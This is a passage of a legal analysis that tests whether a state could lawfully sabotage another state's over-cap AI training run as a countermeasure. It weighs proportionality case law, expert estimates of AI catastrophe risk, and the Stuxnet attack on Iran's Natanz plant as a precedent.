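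The Court also distinguished preparation from action. Czechoslovakia was entitled to build Variant C from November 1991, because it could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement. It acted wrongfully only when it dammed the river. By the same logic, A could prepare an operation on its own territory while it waited for B's answer, and would breach no obligation until it interfered with B.

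### A judge who counted differently

Judge Vereshchetin, dissenting in 1997, thought the diversion of the Danube was a lawful countermeasure. He argued that the Court should have made three separate comparisons, each matching one kind of effect of the breach with the same kind of effect of the countermeasure.

- **Money.** According to Slovakia, Czechoslovakia had spent $2.3 billion on the project by May 1989. Hungary gave no figure for the material damage it had suffered from Variant C.
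- **The environment.** Variant C had a smaller reservoir than the original plan. If Czechoslovakia had given up entirely, a dry canal and idle structures would have endangered the region for years.
- **Water.** Hungary had first kept Czechoslovakia from using its part of the shared river for the purposes they had agreed. Czechoslovakia then took more than its part, but only provisionally, and offered to return to the joint scheme.

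He conceded that Czechoslovakia perhaps should have left more water in the old riverbed, but he thought this was one of many aspects and was not enough to condemn the whole measure.

His method is easier to check than the majority's because a reader can see what he put on each side. It still needs a rule for cases where the three comparisons give different results. The majority in effect decided the case on the third comparison, and a state relying on a large financial loss cannot safely assume that a future court would do otherwise.

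### Mexico's less harmful options

The arbitrators in *Archer Daniels Midland* used a different test. After finding that Mexico adopted its soft drinks tax to protect sugar growers, they also found the tax disproportionate. In the award published by ICSID, they said that Mexico could have sought American compliance through "other measures not impairing the investment protection standards" of the North American Free Trade Agreement.

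The arbitrators reached their conclusion by comparing the obligations on each side. Mexico accused the United States of breaking commitments on sugar trade and on settling disputes between governments, whereas Mexico's tax breached standards that protect private investors. The arbitrators compared this to the Tehran hostages case, in which Iran seized an embassy although it had other ways to respond to alleged American interference.

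The arbitrators did not say which other measures Mexico should have taken. They also could not measure the injury to Mexico, because they had no power to decide whether the United States had done anything wrong. The finding therefore supports asking about alternatives more than it supports any particular way of measuring loss.

Vereshchetin had objected to that question ten years earlier. He pointed out that a state pleading necessity must show it had no other option, and that the Commission's draft did not require this for countermeasures. He also saw no effective alternative for Czechoslovakia, because ending the treaty would have given Hungary what it wanted and the ICJ had taken more than four years to start its hearings. But the arbitrators in the Mexican case set a lighter requirement than necessity does. Mexico had to prefer an option that did not damage investors' protections, though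 the tax did not have to be its only option.

If a court followed them, A would need evidence that, before it interfered with B's computers, it had considered the asset freeze and trade measures open to it.

### Article 51 in trade disputes

The WTO's Appellate Body has used Article 51 in two cases about safeguards, not countermeasures. Safeguards are temporary barriers that a country may raise against a damaging surge of imports, even when the exporters have broken no rule.

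In *Cotton Yarn* (2001), the United States had restricted yarn from Pakistan. The Appellate Body held that an importing country may not blame one exporter for all the damage to its industry unless that exporter's goods caused all of it. It found support in the rule that countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, and quoted Article 51 in full in a footnote. In *Line Pipe* (2002), about steel pipe from South Korea, it relied on the same article to interpret how far a safeguard may go.

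According to the extracts in *Countermeasures*, the Appellate Body said in *Cotton Yarn* that a response must be commensurate with the injury, but in *Line Pipe* that it must be proportionate to the breach. The *Line Pipe* report did then quote Article 51 correctly. A deliberate breach that does little damage would justify a stronger response under the *Line Pipe* wording than under the *Cotton Yarn* wording.

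The rulings give little guidance on how to measure proportionality, but *Cotton Yarn* suggests one limit. If laboratories in several countries have exceeded the cap, A may not attribute all of the resulting injury to B.

### Loss, gravity and rights

The Commission drew a method with three elements from the airline and river cases: the amount of the loss, the gravity of the wrong, and the rights in question. These rights include those of the responsible state as well as the injured state. The position of other affected states may also count.

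A's case is weakest on the amount of the loss. Pan Am lost a service and Czechoslovakia risked an investment of billions, but B's run has so far caused A no measurable financial loss. A could perhaps count what it gave up by keeping its own runs below the cap. The harm that the finished model might do one day raises separate problems. A's case is stronger on gravity, because B's government broke the treaty knowingly and in secret, which is worse than a laboratory exceeding the cap by 1 per cent through a miscalculation. A can also invoke its right to have B respect the cap, while B can invoke its right to be free from interference with its lawful work.

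The wording of Article 51 determines how closely a countermeasure must match the injury. In *Naulilaa*, the arbitrators condemned reprisals "out of all proportion" to the wrong, and in 1978 arbitrators asked whether the American measures were "clearly disproportionate". The Commission's 1996 draft was also worded negatively. A response somewhat heavier than the injury can pass such tests. To limit that latitude, the Commission chose "commensurate" for Article 51, the word the ICJ had used in 1997. It noted that the law of self-defence also states its requirement positively, even though nobody can measure proportionality exactly there either.

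The burden of proof could matter most when the evidence is thin. In 1978 the arbitrators could not tell whether the American measures were proportionate, and the United States won. If the state pleading a countermeasure must prove that its response was commensurate, as Mexico had to, the same uncertainty would count against that state. The 1978 award is therefore a less reliable precedent for A than the American win suggests.

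The 1996 draft measured the response against both the gravity of the wrong and its effects on the injured state. Article 51 measures it primarily against the injury, while taking gravity into account.

### Injury or inducement as the yardstick

Some governments, including the United States, Japan, Ireland and Denmark, have tied proportionality partly to what is needed to induce the responsible state to comply. The Commission accepts in its commentary that the two are connected, because a clearly disproportionate measure may turn out to have been a punishment. But it treats the injury as a separate limit, with a function "partly independent" of whether the measure was necessary. In 2009 the arbitrator in a WTO dispute over American cotton subsidies also read the articles as distinguishing the purpose of countermeasures from their permitted level.

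The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a court values A's injury, taking gravity and principle into account, at $100 million. After B refuses A's demand, A locks B out of the laboratory's computers, which costs B $10 million a day. B expects the finished model to be worth $2 billion and will not give in until the 60th day, when its losses reach $600 million. A may continue for 60 days if the test is what will make B comply, but must stop after about ten if the test is A's injury, even though B is still in breach.

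The answers can also differ in the opposite way. If B would give in after losing $20 million over two days, but A instead suspends a trade concession and the suspension costs B $90 million, the response is smaller than the injury but larger than needed.

The argument for the inducement yardstick is that a strict ceiling lets a determined state continue its breach if it can bear the loss. B could absorb a loss of $100 million, finish a model worth twenty times as much and owe only whatever reparation A could later obtain. The 1978 arbitrators lend this view some support, since they discussed the aim of countermeasures "in the framework of proportionality". But the aim they described was to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to negotiate, which is more modest than forcing compliance by whatever means are needed.

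The objection to this rule is that the permitted damage would grow with the target's stubbornness, however small the wrong. A state that refused on principle to give way over a trivial breach could lawfully face almost any measure short of force. Powerful states would gain most, because they can keep up the pressure longest.

The text better supports the Commission's view, and the ICJ took the same approach in 1997. The Court compared the effects of the diversion with the injury and treated inducement as a separate condition. Necessity can still be an additional limit, as it was against Mexico, where the availability of a less harmful measure was enough to make the tax unlawful. Article 51 does not readily allow A to cause more harm than it suffered because B refuses to comply. A would do better to argue that its injury exceeds $100 million, and the principle behind the cap leaves some room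 for that argument.

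## Weighing a strike against a catastrophe that may never happen

The principle behind the cap may raise the value of A's injury, but A wants to stop the run because it fears what B's finished model might do. Article 51 compares a countermeasure with "the injury suffered", in the past tense, and on day 60 the model has not yet hurt anyone. Whether A may do $600 million of damage therefore depends largely on how much weight the law gives to a disaster that has not happened.

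### Before any breach

Countermeasures respond to a breach that has already occurred, so fear of a future breach cannot justify one. Austria applied this rule to cyber operations in a statement it presented in April 2024, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*. *Countermeasures* quotes Austria as saying that preventive cyber measures taken before a wrongful act "cannot be justified under the law of state responsibility". Austria's examples are exploiting weaknesses in another state's networks and leaving "logic bombs" there, which are hidden code that does damage when triggered.

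The statement is strict because these examples involve preparation more than damage. Just Security infers that Austria regards planting such code as a breach in itself, probably of sovereignty, because a state needs an excuse only for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful.

Suppose A discovers the run on day 10 and hides code in the laboratory's network on day 20, to be ready when the run passes the cap on day 40. On Austria's view, A broke the law on day 20, and B's later breach does not excuse that. A could still develop its tools at home. Germany's 2021 position allows a state to explore foreign systems to plan a countermeasure and judge its side effects, but only if the exploration itself meets the requirements for countermeasures, the first of which is a prior wrong by the other state.

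Denmark's 2023 position would let a state take countermeasures before it is harmed, but still requires a wrongful act. It says that states "cannot be presumed to have to suffer actual harm" before they respond. Denmark was thinking of a cyber operation that the victim's defences had stopped, which may be unlawful even though it did no damage. The Czech Republic likewise says that a lack of physical damage does not rule out a justified countermeasure.

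Once B's training run exceeds the treaty cap, B is in breach, so A does not need a theory of anticipatory countermeasures. To show that its response is proportionate, however, A needs a reason to count harm that the breach may cause later. A state with no such treaty is in a weaker position, because it would have to plead necessity or find a rule that makes creating the danger itself unlawful.

### When creating a risk is the breach

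States often prohibit conduct because of what it might lead to. Under the treaty between A and B, for example, B commits a breach by exceeding the cap even if the model turns out to be harmless. If there were no treaty, someone defending sabotage might argue that general international law prohibits states from creating grave risks for one another. The best recent support for that argument comes from a case about the climate.

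In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations in respect of climate change, the International Court of Justice found that customary law requires every state to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. The duty applies even where "no harm has yet been caused", if there is a risk of significant future harm. To decide whether such a risk exists, the Court considers the probability and severity of the harm together. The more probable and severe the harm, the more a state has to do.

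A state breaks this duty by failing to take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. The Court added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. The state must stop the act in either case, but it owes reparation only for damage that the injured state can prove.

In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée, who teaches law at the University of Toronto, calls the Court's statement about risk a crucial clarification. She explains that two earlier judgments, about pulp mills in Uruguay and construction along the San Juan River in Central America, could be read to mean that a state that skipped preventive steps was in breach only if harm followed. She thinks a failure to assess the risk could now be a breach on its own.

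By analogy, a government that trained a very dangerous model without assessing the risks might be in breach from the first day. This analogy is far from established law, because the opinion concerns environmental harm. The Court did quote its broader statement from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. But A would still have to identify which of its rights the training violates.

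The Court also had firmer evidence than A would have. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", partly because scientific reports by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change leave no serious dispute about the risk.

Even if a court accepted the analogy, a general duty of prevention, unlike a cap, might not give A a right to have the run stopped. Due diligence requires care, and a state can take care while it continues a dangerous activity. B might comply by assessing the model's risks, adding safeguards and consulting the states in danger. If B's breach was its failure to do those things, a countermeasure could only aim to make B do them, and A would have to end it once B complied, even if the run continued.

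A might also have trouble showing that it is the injured state. The Court described the duty to protect the climate as owed to all states, so any of them may demand that a breach stop. But a state that is not itself injured cannot claim reparation for itself, and the Court did not list countermeasures among the claims such a state may make. The larger the feared disaster, the harder it may be for A to show that the breach specially affects it, because a danger to all of humanity threatens every state. Some governments, including Austria, would let states that are not injured take countermeasures over duties owed to everyone, but Austria warns that proportionality then limits them significantly.

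The opinion also endorses precaution, the idea that a state should not put off preventing serious harm because the science is uncertain. The Court used precaution to define how carefully a state must manage activities under its own jurisdiction or control. On that reasoning, B must take an uncertain danger seriously, but A gains no right to interfere in B.

### Counting only the injury so far

The opinion helps explain how B can be in breach before anyone is hurt. It does not establish how serious the breach is, which A needs to know to judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate under Article 51.

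On the most literal reading, A may count only what it has lost by the day it acts. B's model has done A no damage so far, but B has ignored A's right under the treaty, and the Commission treated the importance of the principle at stake as part of the injury, so the total is above zero. If a court put it at $100 million, as in the earlier example, A could lock B out of its computers for about ten days. Destroying the $600 million model would do six times as much damage as that injury would justify.

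This method's advantage is that both governments can produce evidence and a judge can check it. It also allows some future losses to count. The arbitrators in the 1978 airline case considered what Pan Am would lose on flights it had only planned, and the ICJ accepted that Czechoslovakia faced considerable losses if its works stayed idle. But those losses followed directly from the breach, whereas B's model could cause a catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong.

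The method weakens rules against dangerous conduct, because B can absorb a countermeasure that costs it $100 million and carry on. If the disaster then happens, A's injury becomes enormous, but by then no countermeasure can prevent it.

### Counting the feared loss times its probability

A could instead treat the risk as a loss it has already incurred, in the way an insurer puts a price on a house that has not burned down. The calculation would be:

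*permitted damage = feared loss × probability that the run causes it × share of that risk that the strike removes*

The last term is needed because a strike rarely removes the whole danger. B may restart the training run, or a laboratory in a third country may train a similar model. Suppose the feared loss is $10 trillion and the strike removes a tenth of the risk.

| Probability that the run causes the disaster | Expected loss | Damage the strike may do | Is $600 million within the limit? |
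|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $100 million | No |
| 0.06% | $6 billion | $600 million | Exactly at the limit |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

The strike becomes proportionate at a probability of 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700. Nobody has the data to tell a risk of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.07 per cent, yet the strike is lawful only at the higher figure. The permitted damage grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, although B has done the same thing in both.

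The other two numbers are just as hard to estimate. If ruining the run delays B by only 60 days, it might remove a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, and A would need a probability of 0.6 per cent. If A values human extinction at $1,000 trillion, a probability of six in a million is enough.

A should also subtract the expected cost of the dangers the strike itself creates. A one in a thousand chance of starting a conflict that costs $1 trillion would mean deducting $1 billion, which would cancel the whole benefit in the 0.1 per cent row.

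Even a generous result would only set an upper limit on the damage A could do. The ban on force would still apply, and Denmark says that countermeasures may not go beyond what is necessary to end the illegal conduct. A could not do $100 billion of damage to stop a run that it could stop with much less. But a strike that did $600 million of damage might pass that test, and its proportionality would still depend entirely on A's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

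### How far expert estimates differ

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from the audience at an event at Harvard, whose mean estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap.

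Prominent individuals differ even more, with estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9 per cent, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at between 10 and 25 per cent. Dan Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage, puts it above 80 per cent. A government that relied on his figure would assume a risk at least sixteen times as high as a government that relied on the median estimate from researchers in the 2023 survey.

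Some surveys cover smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in June. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts, according to the University of Queensland (2026). With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Such a catastrophe could be far smaller than the one A fears, since $100 billion is a hundredth of $10 trillion.

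The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The survey asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and a separate question covered a smaller AI harm event. To assess the disaster it fears, A would need an answer to the first question, because a high probability of the smaller event is little evidence that the larger one is likely.

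Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. It adds that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

These estimates are also about AI in general, whereas A needs a figure for one run. Suppose B's run is one of 100 equally dangerous runs that laboratories around the world will carry out, and A again counts the disaster as a loss of $10 trillion. The median from the 2023 survey gives each run a risk of 0.05 per cent. A may then do up to $500 million of damage, so destroying the model is unlawful. The mean gives each run a risk of about 0.16 per cent and permits up to $1.6 billion of damage, so destroying the model is lawful. Both figures come from the same survey, and the result depends on which average A chooses. It also depends on the number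 of runs, which is another guess.

### What B does with the finished model

Completing a training run does not by itself hurt anyone outside the laboratory. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model. B might test the finished model, find that it does not behave as intended, and shelve it. If A destroys the model during training because of the harm its release might do, A may be counting harm from a release that B would have called off anyway.

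A's probability is therefore the product of several others. Suppose B is 90 per cent likely to finish the run, the model is 20 per cent likely to be dangerous, B is 50 per cent likely to release a dangerous model, and such a release is 1 per cent likely to end in catastrophe. The product is 0.09 per cent, so A could do up to $900 million of damage. If B is only 10 per cent likely to release a dangerous model, the product falls to 0.018 per cent and the limit to $180 million. Whether A could lawfully destroy $600 million of work therefore depends on how likely B is to release a dangerous model, and B has not yet made that decision.

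A cannot assume that a shelved model is safe. Someone might steal it, the laboratory might use it internally with bad results, or B might reverse its decision. But A can ask B about its plans. If B offered to keep the model locked away and let A's inspectors confirm it, A would have better evidence about the later risk than spying is likely to provide. If A never asked, it would struggle to convince a court that it had estimated the risk as well as it could.

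### Whether grave risk should count

The argument for counting grave risk is that rules such as the cap exist to prevent a disaster. If the disaster counts only once it happens, the injured state can make only a token response while prevention is still possible, and reparation may be worthless afterwards. The climate opinion gives this argument some support, because the Court used the probability and severity of harm to decide how careful a state must be. It would be odd if the same danger did not also affect how firmly another state may respond to a serious lack of care.

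The argument sets no clear limit on the damage a state may cause. There is no agreed value for preventing extinction, so a government can justify almost any non-forcible damage by raising the value it places on human survival. A necessity requirement would rule out gratuitous damage, but it would still allow an enormous loss in response to a small breach if stopping the breach required it.

A would also be judging its own case, and courts could hardly correct its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk if it is wrong about the breach. This deters unfounded countermeasures because a court can determine whether B exceeded the cap. But if A puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and none follows, the outcome doesn't show whether A was right, because a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance would fail to occur 99 times out of 100. A may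 also have based its figure on secret intelligence, and it gains commercially if B's laboratory falls behind.

B can do the same calculation. Suppose one of A's runs exceeds the cap by 1 per cent through a miscalculation. B could claim that A's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and that stopping the run would remove a tenth of the risk. The calculation would then allow B to do $10 billion of damage in response to a minor breach. If the general duty of prevention also covered AI, states could make such claims against any government they accused of supervising its laboratories carelessly, even without a treaty.

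The wording of Article 51 also counts against multiplying the catastrophe's harm by its probability. The Commission chose that wording to limit states' latitude, so it is unlikely to let a state increase the permitted damage a thousandfold by changing its forecast.

These objections are strongest against turning a forecast into a sum of money. They are weaker against giving the danger some weight.

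### Letting the danger in through gravity and rights

Article 51 lets a court take a possible catastrophe into account, because the court must consider the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question as well as the injury. The Commission explained that the importance of the interest the broken rule protects is relevant. A cap meant to prevent mass deaths protects a more important interest than a rule about customs forms, so breaking the cap is more serious.

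A judge could assess this from B's conduct, without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The relevant evidence would be how far the run exceeded the cap, whether B knew, what its own tests had shown and which safeguards it had in place. A secret run at ten times the cap, continued after B's engineers had warned that the model was dangerous, would be a much graver breach than an accidental excess of 1 per cent. If the treaty between A and B described runs above the cap as a threat to them both, as the draft treaty on superintelligence describes superintelligent AI, B could hardly dismiss the danger as A's invention.

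The rights in question include B's, and other states' positions may also count. A's case could be stronger if other states face the same danger, and B's could be stronger if any rely on the laboratory's computers for their own research.

This approach is vague, because no tribunal has said how much a serious danger adds to the permitted response, and a judge might privately do the multiplication and call the result gravity. But it has a limit, because the danger adjusts a comparison that starts with the injury. The 1978 arbitrators accepted a heavier measure because the principle was important. Their reasoning supports a response somewhat larger than the material loss, but provides little support for one hundreds of times larger.

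This reading also fits Article 51 best. The first method gives almost no weight to the purpose of the broken rule, and the second measures proportionality against a forecast instead of the injury. If A's injury is worth $100 million, the gravity of a deliberate and dangerous breach might plausibly justify two or three times that amount, which would extend the lockout from ten days to 20 or 30. That range is a guess, but destroying the model would require a factor of six, and A would also have to justify the loss of any work B had done lawfully below the cap.

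A lockout also suits an uncertain danger better than destroying the model does. A has a stronger case for continuing the lockout if it learns during the first ten days that B's engineers have ignored alarming test results. If B shows that the model is harmless, the breach is less grave and A's case for a long lockout weakens. If A had destroyed the model on day 61, it would have destroyed $600 million of B's work based on what it believed that day.

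## Stuxnet tested against the conditions

At least one government has probably made a choice like A's about a different technology. In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet software attacked Natanz, a plant where Iran enriches uranium. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. Iran says its programme is civilian, but several governments feared it was working towards a weapon. Whoever wrote Stuxnet hid the sabotage from the plant's operators and has never officially admitted to it.

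### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) describes how Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors so that they would shake themselves to pieces, while the operators saw recordings of normal running. The attacks were short, with weeks of ordinary operation between them. An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves on some of the machines. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013), this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious.

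The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred this from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 groups in one section.

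But these centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or almost 900 machines at a plant of that size. Albright and his co-authors could not rule out bad manufacturing, or confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment Stuxnet looked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose that winter. Iran's president said the attackers had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

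Estimates of the delay vary just as much. The Washington Times (2013) mentions figures of up to two years. A later report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

The main public evidence of who was behind Stuxnet is The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012). The article, which relies on participants in the programme, reports that the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet and that President Obama accelerated a campaign begun under President Bush. Neither government has confirmed this. Roscini calls the evidence circumstantial at best and assumes for the sake of argument that states were responsible.

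### Whether Iran had broken an obligation

Roscini thinks Stuxnet at least violated Iran's sovereignty, so whoever launched it needed a legal justification. A countermeasure must respond to a prior wrongful act by the target state. Customary law does not forbid states to build or own nuclear weapons, so he looks for an Iranian breach of a more specific obligation, on the facts as they stood in November 2013.

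- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** As a party without nuclear weapons, Iran promised in Article II not to manufacture or acquire them. Roscini found no conclusive proof that it had broken this promise. If "manufacture" means only designing and constructing warheads, he saw no evidence of a breach at all.
- **The safeguards agreement.** Iran also has an agreement with the IAEA about inspections, and its past failures may have breached that. Roscini argues that this was not automatically a breach of the treaty, because Article III only requires members to conclude such an agreement.
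- **Security Council resolutions.** From 2006 the Council required Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran carried on. Roscini treats this breach as uncontroversial, though he leaves open whether the Council may take away a state's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

Iran had committed a prior wrong, but the most firmly established one was disobeying the Security Council. Nobody could prove that Iran was building a bomb, which was the breach people actually feared.

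### Who was entitled to respond

Roscini thinks the countermeasures defence fails mainly because neither the United States nor Israel was an injured state. When a state breaches an obligation owed to a group of states, Article 42 of the ILC Articles treats a member as injured if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach "radically" changes the position of all the other members as regards their own further performance of the obligation. The Commission's examples include disarmament treaties, under which each state limits its arms only on condition that the others do.

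Roscini doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the test in Article 42, because the treaty treats its members unequally. It lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so the United States has no duty to forgo them that an Iranian bomb could affect. A neighbour of Iran that had renounced nuclear weapons could make a stronger complaint. But the test covers all the states to which Iran owes the obligation, including the nuclear powers.

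The other two breaches did not justify a countermeasure either. If Iran owed its inspection duties only to the IAEA, the injured party was the IAEA, not a state. Iran owed all UN members a duty to obey the Security Council, and Roscini saw none that the breach specially affected. Israel's position was weaker still, since it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

That leaves countermeasures by states that are not injured, which Article 54 neither allows nor forbids. Roscini adds that such states arguably lose any right to act alone once the Council has imposed mandatory sanctions. He acknowledges that Happold disagrees about whether the treaty's members are injured when one of them breaches its safeguards duties, and that Calamita denies that Council sanctions exclude countermeasures by individual states.

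### Whether Iran had received a demand

Roscini says that nobody called on Iran to comply, gave it notice or offered to negotiate before Stuxnet. The first claim seems too strict. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council adopted five resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between then and the end of 2008, before the main attacks. The resolutions named Iran and the activity it had to stop, which was the activity Stuxnet targeted. If a collective protest can serve as a demand to comply, as Dias argues, these resolutions are a very clear example.

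The Security Council resolutions that serve as the required demand also put the Council in charge of the response, so they may have removed individual states' right to act on that demand. None of them mentioned cyber operations, and several governments said in the Council's debates that the resolutions did not permit force.

Nobody gave notice of a decision to take countermeasures. Roscini thinks a duty to give notice is "probably unrealistic" for cyber operations, for much the same reasons as the governments that hold the flexible view. He still sees some room for covert measures, because a notice need not disclose their content or timing. Iran arguably already had an offer to negotiate, because diplomatic talks were under way when experts discovered Stuxnet, though Roscini notes that the operation may have hampered those talks.

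Roscini's argument about timing and content covers a state that hides what it is about to do, but Stuxnet also hid what had already happened. An engineer who sees normal readings and broken rotors will suspect a fault in the rotors, and Iran had no reason to connect the breakages with the Security Council's demands. Software designed this way can delay a programme, but it can hardly induce a government to change its policy. Roscini says that a countermeasure must aim to secure compliance, but he does not consider how Stuxnet's concealment affects that requirement.

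### Broken machines and proportionality

On reversibility, Roscini compares Stuxnet with an attack that only overloads a computer system with requests. Other things being equal, the overload attack would be preferable because it does not alter or corrupt anything. But such attacks are unlikely to work against nuclear plants, which usually have no internet connection. Roscini never says outright that Stuxnet failed the reversibility condition.

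The saboteurs could not restore a shattered centrifuge, but Iran could replace it, and the plant was designed for quick replacement. The severity of the loss depended on Iran's supply of materials. The report quoted in the Iran Times estimated that Iran had material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, of which it had installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine breakage. That left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, so losing another 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve.

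Roscini regards proportionality as essentially a technical matter of confining the damage, and considers Stuxnet a good example. It did little harm to computers that lacked the set-up used at Natanz, and its developers programmed it to erase itself in June 2012. Albright and colleagues were more worried, because it appeared to have spread unintentionally and well beyond its target. The two assessments can both be right, because Stuxnet reached many computers but damaged few of them.

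But careful targeting limits only the harm to outsiders. Article 51 also requires comparing the damage to Iran with the injury to the state that acted, and Roscini has no injury to compare because he finds no injured state. Anyone who disagrees with him would have to put a value on a neighbour's interest in not facing a bomb that Iran had not built. A has the same difficulty valuing its injury from a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

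He also argues that answering in kind may help with proportionality but would be self-defeating under a non-proliferation treaty, whose members share an interest in preventing a general collapse. This applies directly to a computing cap, because if A responded to B's oversized run with one of its own, the response might be proportionate and still help to destroy the cap.

### Whether it was a use of force

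If Stuxnet was a use of force, Article 50 excludes it as a countermeasure, regardless of the other conditions. Roscini thinks there could be little doubt that it was, if it physically damaged the centrifuges and significantly disrupted the plant. Buchan, in *Cyber Attacks*, also concludes that it breached the UN Charter's ban on force. A 2011 post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?*, leaned the same way but called the issues debatable.

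The experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, according to their leader, Michael Schmitt, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Schmitt's *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* (2014) still described the armed-attack question as contested.

The main dissent relies on how governments reacted. In Roscini's summary, Fidler (2011) argued in *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* that governments' silence amounted to acquiescence. Fidler also suggested that they did not think the rules on force applied. On this view, the big cyber powers want a higher threshold for cyber operations so that they can keep conducting them.

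Roscini replies that silence means little when no state has admitted or defended the act. Other governments may have been pleased about the delay, unsure of the facts, or keen to do the same. Iran did object. In 2012 its foreign minister told the UN that the attack was "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter, and the following year members of its UN mission referred to the ban on the use of force in a newspaper article.

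In *Israel, Cyber Sabotage and International Law* (2021), Corn writes that not every operation causing physical damage is a use of force. But he also quotes the test that Roy Schöndorf had set out for Israel a few months earlier, which treats a cyber operation as force when it is expected to cause physical damage that would count as force if caused by conventional means. Breaking 1,000 centrifuges with explosives would plainly count, so Stuxnet appears to have been a use of force by Israel's own published standard.

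Roscini also considers whether the law should be more lenient towards sabotage that kills nobody and serves a good cause. In a 1988 article, Romana Sadurska argued that states treat threats of force as a lesser wrong than force itself, and Roscini asks whether the same could be true of cyber attacks. He rejects the analogy because the ICJ held in 1996 that a threat is illegal whenever the force threatened would be. He accepts that the law may become more tolerant, but finds that for now neither the use of cyber means nor the aim of stopping proliferation justifies special treatment. Someone who wanted an exception for sabotaging dangerous AI would need to show more than that the method is harmless or the goal important.

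Roscini had written in Arms Control Law's *Did Stuxnet breach the UN Charter's 'Principles'?* (2012) that if Stuxnet was not force, it was still an unlawful intervention unless it qualified as a countermeasure. Either way, Iran may have acquired rights against the saboteur. Dan Joyner, an American scholar of non-proliferation law, argued in Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013) that Iran could lawfully have seized some American and Israeli merchant ships as a countermeasure, though he thought it would be very unwise. He considered American and Israeli authorship fairly well established. Roscini replied beneath the post that the proof was too weak, and that this was an almost insurmountable obstacle for Iran. Denying responsibility thus gave the saboteur some protection against lawful countermeasures, but it also meant that the saboteur offered no legal defence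 of its own.

### The legal ground for the open strikes

No state has publicly offered a legal justification for Stuxnet. When Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, both had to give one, because the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council.

Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025. In a letter forwarded in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025), the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and called the operation a last resort after diplomacy had failed. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2025), it claimed collective self-defence of Israel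 and said that peaceful measures "were exhausted".

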